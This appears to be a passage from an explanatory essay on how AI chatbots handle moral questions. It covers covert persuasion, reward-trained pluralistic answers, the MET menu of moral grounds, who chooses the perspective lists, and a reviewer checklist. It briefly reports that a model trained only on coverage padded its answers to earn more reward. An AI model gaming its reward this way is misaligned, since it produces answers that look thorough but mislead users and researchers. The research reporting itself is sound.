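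High ratings often drift towards the middle when people rate something again, although Teng and colleagues report checks that ruled this out as an explanation for their results. The similar convincingness scores don't prove that nobody noticed the pressure. Still, the experiment supports the critic's worry that people can change their minds without knowing that someone is trying to change them. A slanted survey could work the same way, though its influence would normally be accidental and much weaker.

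Defenders of surveys can reply that stating a view openly doesn't make people resist it. More than 30% of the participants in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) completely reversed a moral judgment after reading a model's counterarguments. Teng and colleagues also cite a study in which a biased writing assistant shifted people's attitudes even though the researchers had warned them about the bias. And people can only dispute a verdict with the ideas they have. A daughter who has never wondered why the caring fell to her and not her brothers won't raise that as an objection, but she might if she had read the care ethicists' entry.

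Scale matters as well, because a popular chatbot might give the same opinion about the care home to every family in the country, while a friend's opinion is one of several that the user will hear. However, the full title of *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) adds that neither kind of advice "changes incentivised behaviour", so advice may change what people say more than what they do. An experiment with incentives is very different from a decision about a mother's care, though.

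The critic is right that surveys often hide agreement. If the mother understands the risks and paid help would keep her just as safe at home, supporters of all five views in the rewrite would probably condemn tricking her into moving. A chatbot should say so plainly and save the survey for harder cases, such as when the mother only partly understands the risks. It can then offer a verdict if the user wants one, along with the facts that would change it. A student comparing theories for an essay has less use for a verdict.

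### Training a model to cover more views

Developers could also train a model to give wider answers without being asked. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* describes a method for small models. The researchers started with ValuePrism, a dataset of everyday situations. A model had written several perspectives on each situation and classed them as values, rights or duties, and people had then reviewed them. The researchers removed near-duplicate perspectives and had another model add more where too few remained. The resulting dataset had 30,781 situations with at least five perspectives each.

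They next trained a program to judge whether two sentences express the same perspective. The model in training wrote several answers to each situation, and the researchers adjusted it towards the answers that earned more than the others. Each answer's reward was:

reward = coverage (up to 1.5) + uniqueness (up to 0.3) + format (up to 0.2)

Coverage depends on the share of the reference perspectives that the answer matches, and one sentence can't match two of them. Uniqueness depends on how few of the answer's perspectives repeat one another. When the researchers left uniqueness out of the reward, the model kept making its answers longer to match more perspectives. When they included it, the length levelled off. Rewarding a model only for covering more views is therefore likely to produce padded answers.

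On test situations from the same dataset, the method raised Qwen3-8B's score from 21.0 to 47.2 on a measure of how well its answers matched the reference perspectives. GPT-5.4, a much larger model, scored 39.2 when told to give multiple perspectives. The comparison is unfair to GPT-5.4 because it was told to give historical, technical, ethical, social, economic and future-oriented viewpoints, while the reference set contained values, rights and duties. Qwen3-8B had also been trained on the reference format, which GPT-5.4 was not shown.

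OP-Bench is a better test because it uses opinions that real people wrote. The trained Qwen3-8B scored 0.428 on it, while the untrained version scored 0.337 when instructed to give several perspectives. Training brought the small model close to the score of a large one, GPT-5.4, which got 0.441. The researchers had changed the benchmark's scoring instructions to credit an answer for containing a person's view, even if the answer as a whole didn't represent that person. This makes sense for surveys, but it makes the scores incomparable with other published results.

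The trained model's answers don't name moral theories. One sample answer, about stealing from a corrupt government to repay the people it robbed, lists 13 perspectives, including the right to property, the duty not to steal, the rule of law and the duty to uphold the law, though those four look more like two. The user with the ageing mother would probably get autonomy, safety and a duty to care for parents. That is a list of considerations, so it has the advantages and drawbacks of that remedy.

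*MET*'s researchers, who include the moral philosopher Peter Railton, instead wrote a menu of 37 "grounds" for moral reasoning, divided into six groups. Only eight are ethical theories, and the others include sources of moral authority, lists of human values and ways to handle uncertainty. A model selects the grounds that suit a dilemma, then reasons from them in the user's language.

In an extended version, MET-D, the researchers also trained the model on invented dilemmas. Each dilemma came with a character whose priorities determined the right answer, and the model was trained on its own reasoning only when it had reached that answer. The researchers tested three small models on dilemmas in six languages. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, had adapted the English originals to local life in the other five languages, and native speakers had checked and corrected the adapted situations.

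MET-D raised the models' scores on these dilemmas by an average of 3.7 points out of 100. The menu alone was less useful. Averaged over three benchmarks, it raised one model's score by 0.8 points and lowered the other two by 0.5 and 3.5 points. Models often selected a ground and then ignored it. In 20 English cases, one model used 52% of its chosen grounds before training and 61% afterwards. The researchers found that it sometimes mentioned more grounds without weighing them against each other, which is another example of tokenism.

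These scores measure whether a model can work out what a particular character would decide, not whether a reader would get a fair picture of the alternatives. The menu also contains no Confucian or religious ethics. The researchers found that "contractarianism" was especially helpful in Korean and Chinese, and they connect this with Confucian ideas of mutual obligation, but their description of the theory doesn't mention parents, children or roles. If a Korean user asked about her mother, the model could bring up filial duty only under another heading, such as care ethics or established social roles.

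### Who chooses the list

Both methods shift the choice of list to the designers, or to whatever the designers rely on. In the first method, a model proposed most of the perspectives and people judged them. Wu and Bodhwani point out that even a very diverse panel can't reveal a view missing from the candidates. Giving the remaining views different weights can't restore it either. In *MET*, a few academics chose the list.

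A model without this training also has a list of moral theories, probably drawn from the texts it learned from and the tastes of the people who rated its answers. Training at least makes the selection deliberate, which makes it easier to criticise. *MET* has the advantage here because its menu fits on two pages, and adding filial duty would take a name, a one-line description and some translation. Correcting the other method's list would mean going through 30,781 situations.

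Wu and Bodhwani recommend that such datasets record who proposed each view, who validated it and where the validators disagreed. They also want researchers to look for views that models rarely produce. For the care-home question, that would mean asking Confucian scholars, imams, paid carers and people who live in care homes what was missing from a draft list before anyone trains a model on it.

### A checklist for reviewers

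1. Find the rule of selection. Does the survey say what its list represents, and does the list fit that description?
2. Look for a fact or a law that settles part of the question before any theory comes in.
3. Think of a view that the survey omits. Would it supply a different verdict, reason or question? If not, the omission is harmless.
4. Cross out every entry that only repeats another entry's reason.
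5. Show each entry to someone who holds the view. Would they accept it as a description of what they think?
6. Count the words and the objections for each view. If one view has no objections, ask why.
7. Cover everything except the last sentence. Can you guess which choice it favours?
8. Put the same question to the model ten times in new chats. Do the same views appear, and does the same one always come first?
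9. If the developer supplied a list or trained the model on one, find out who wrote it and whether outsiders can add to it.
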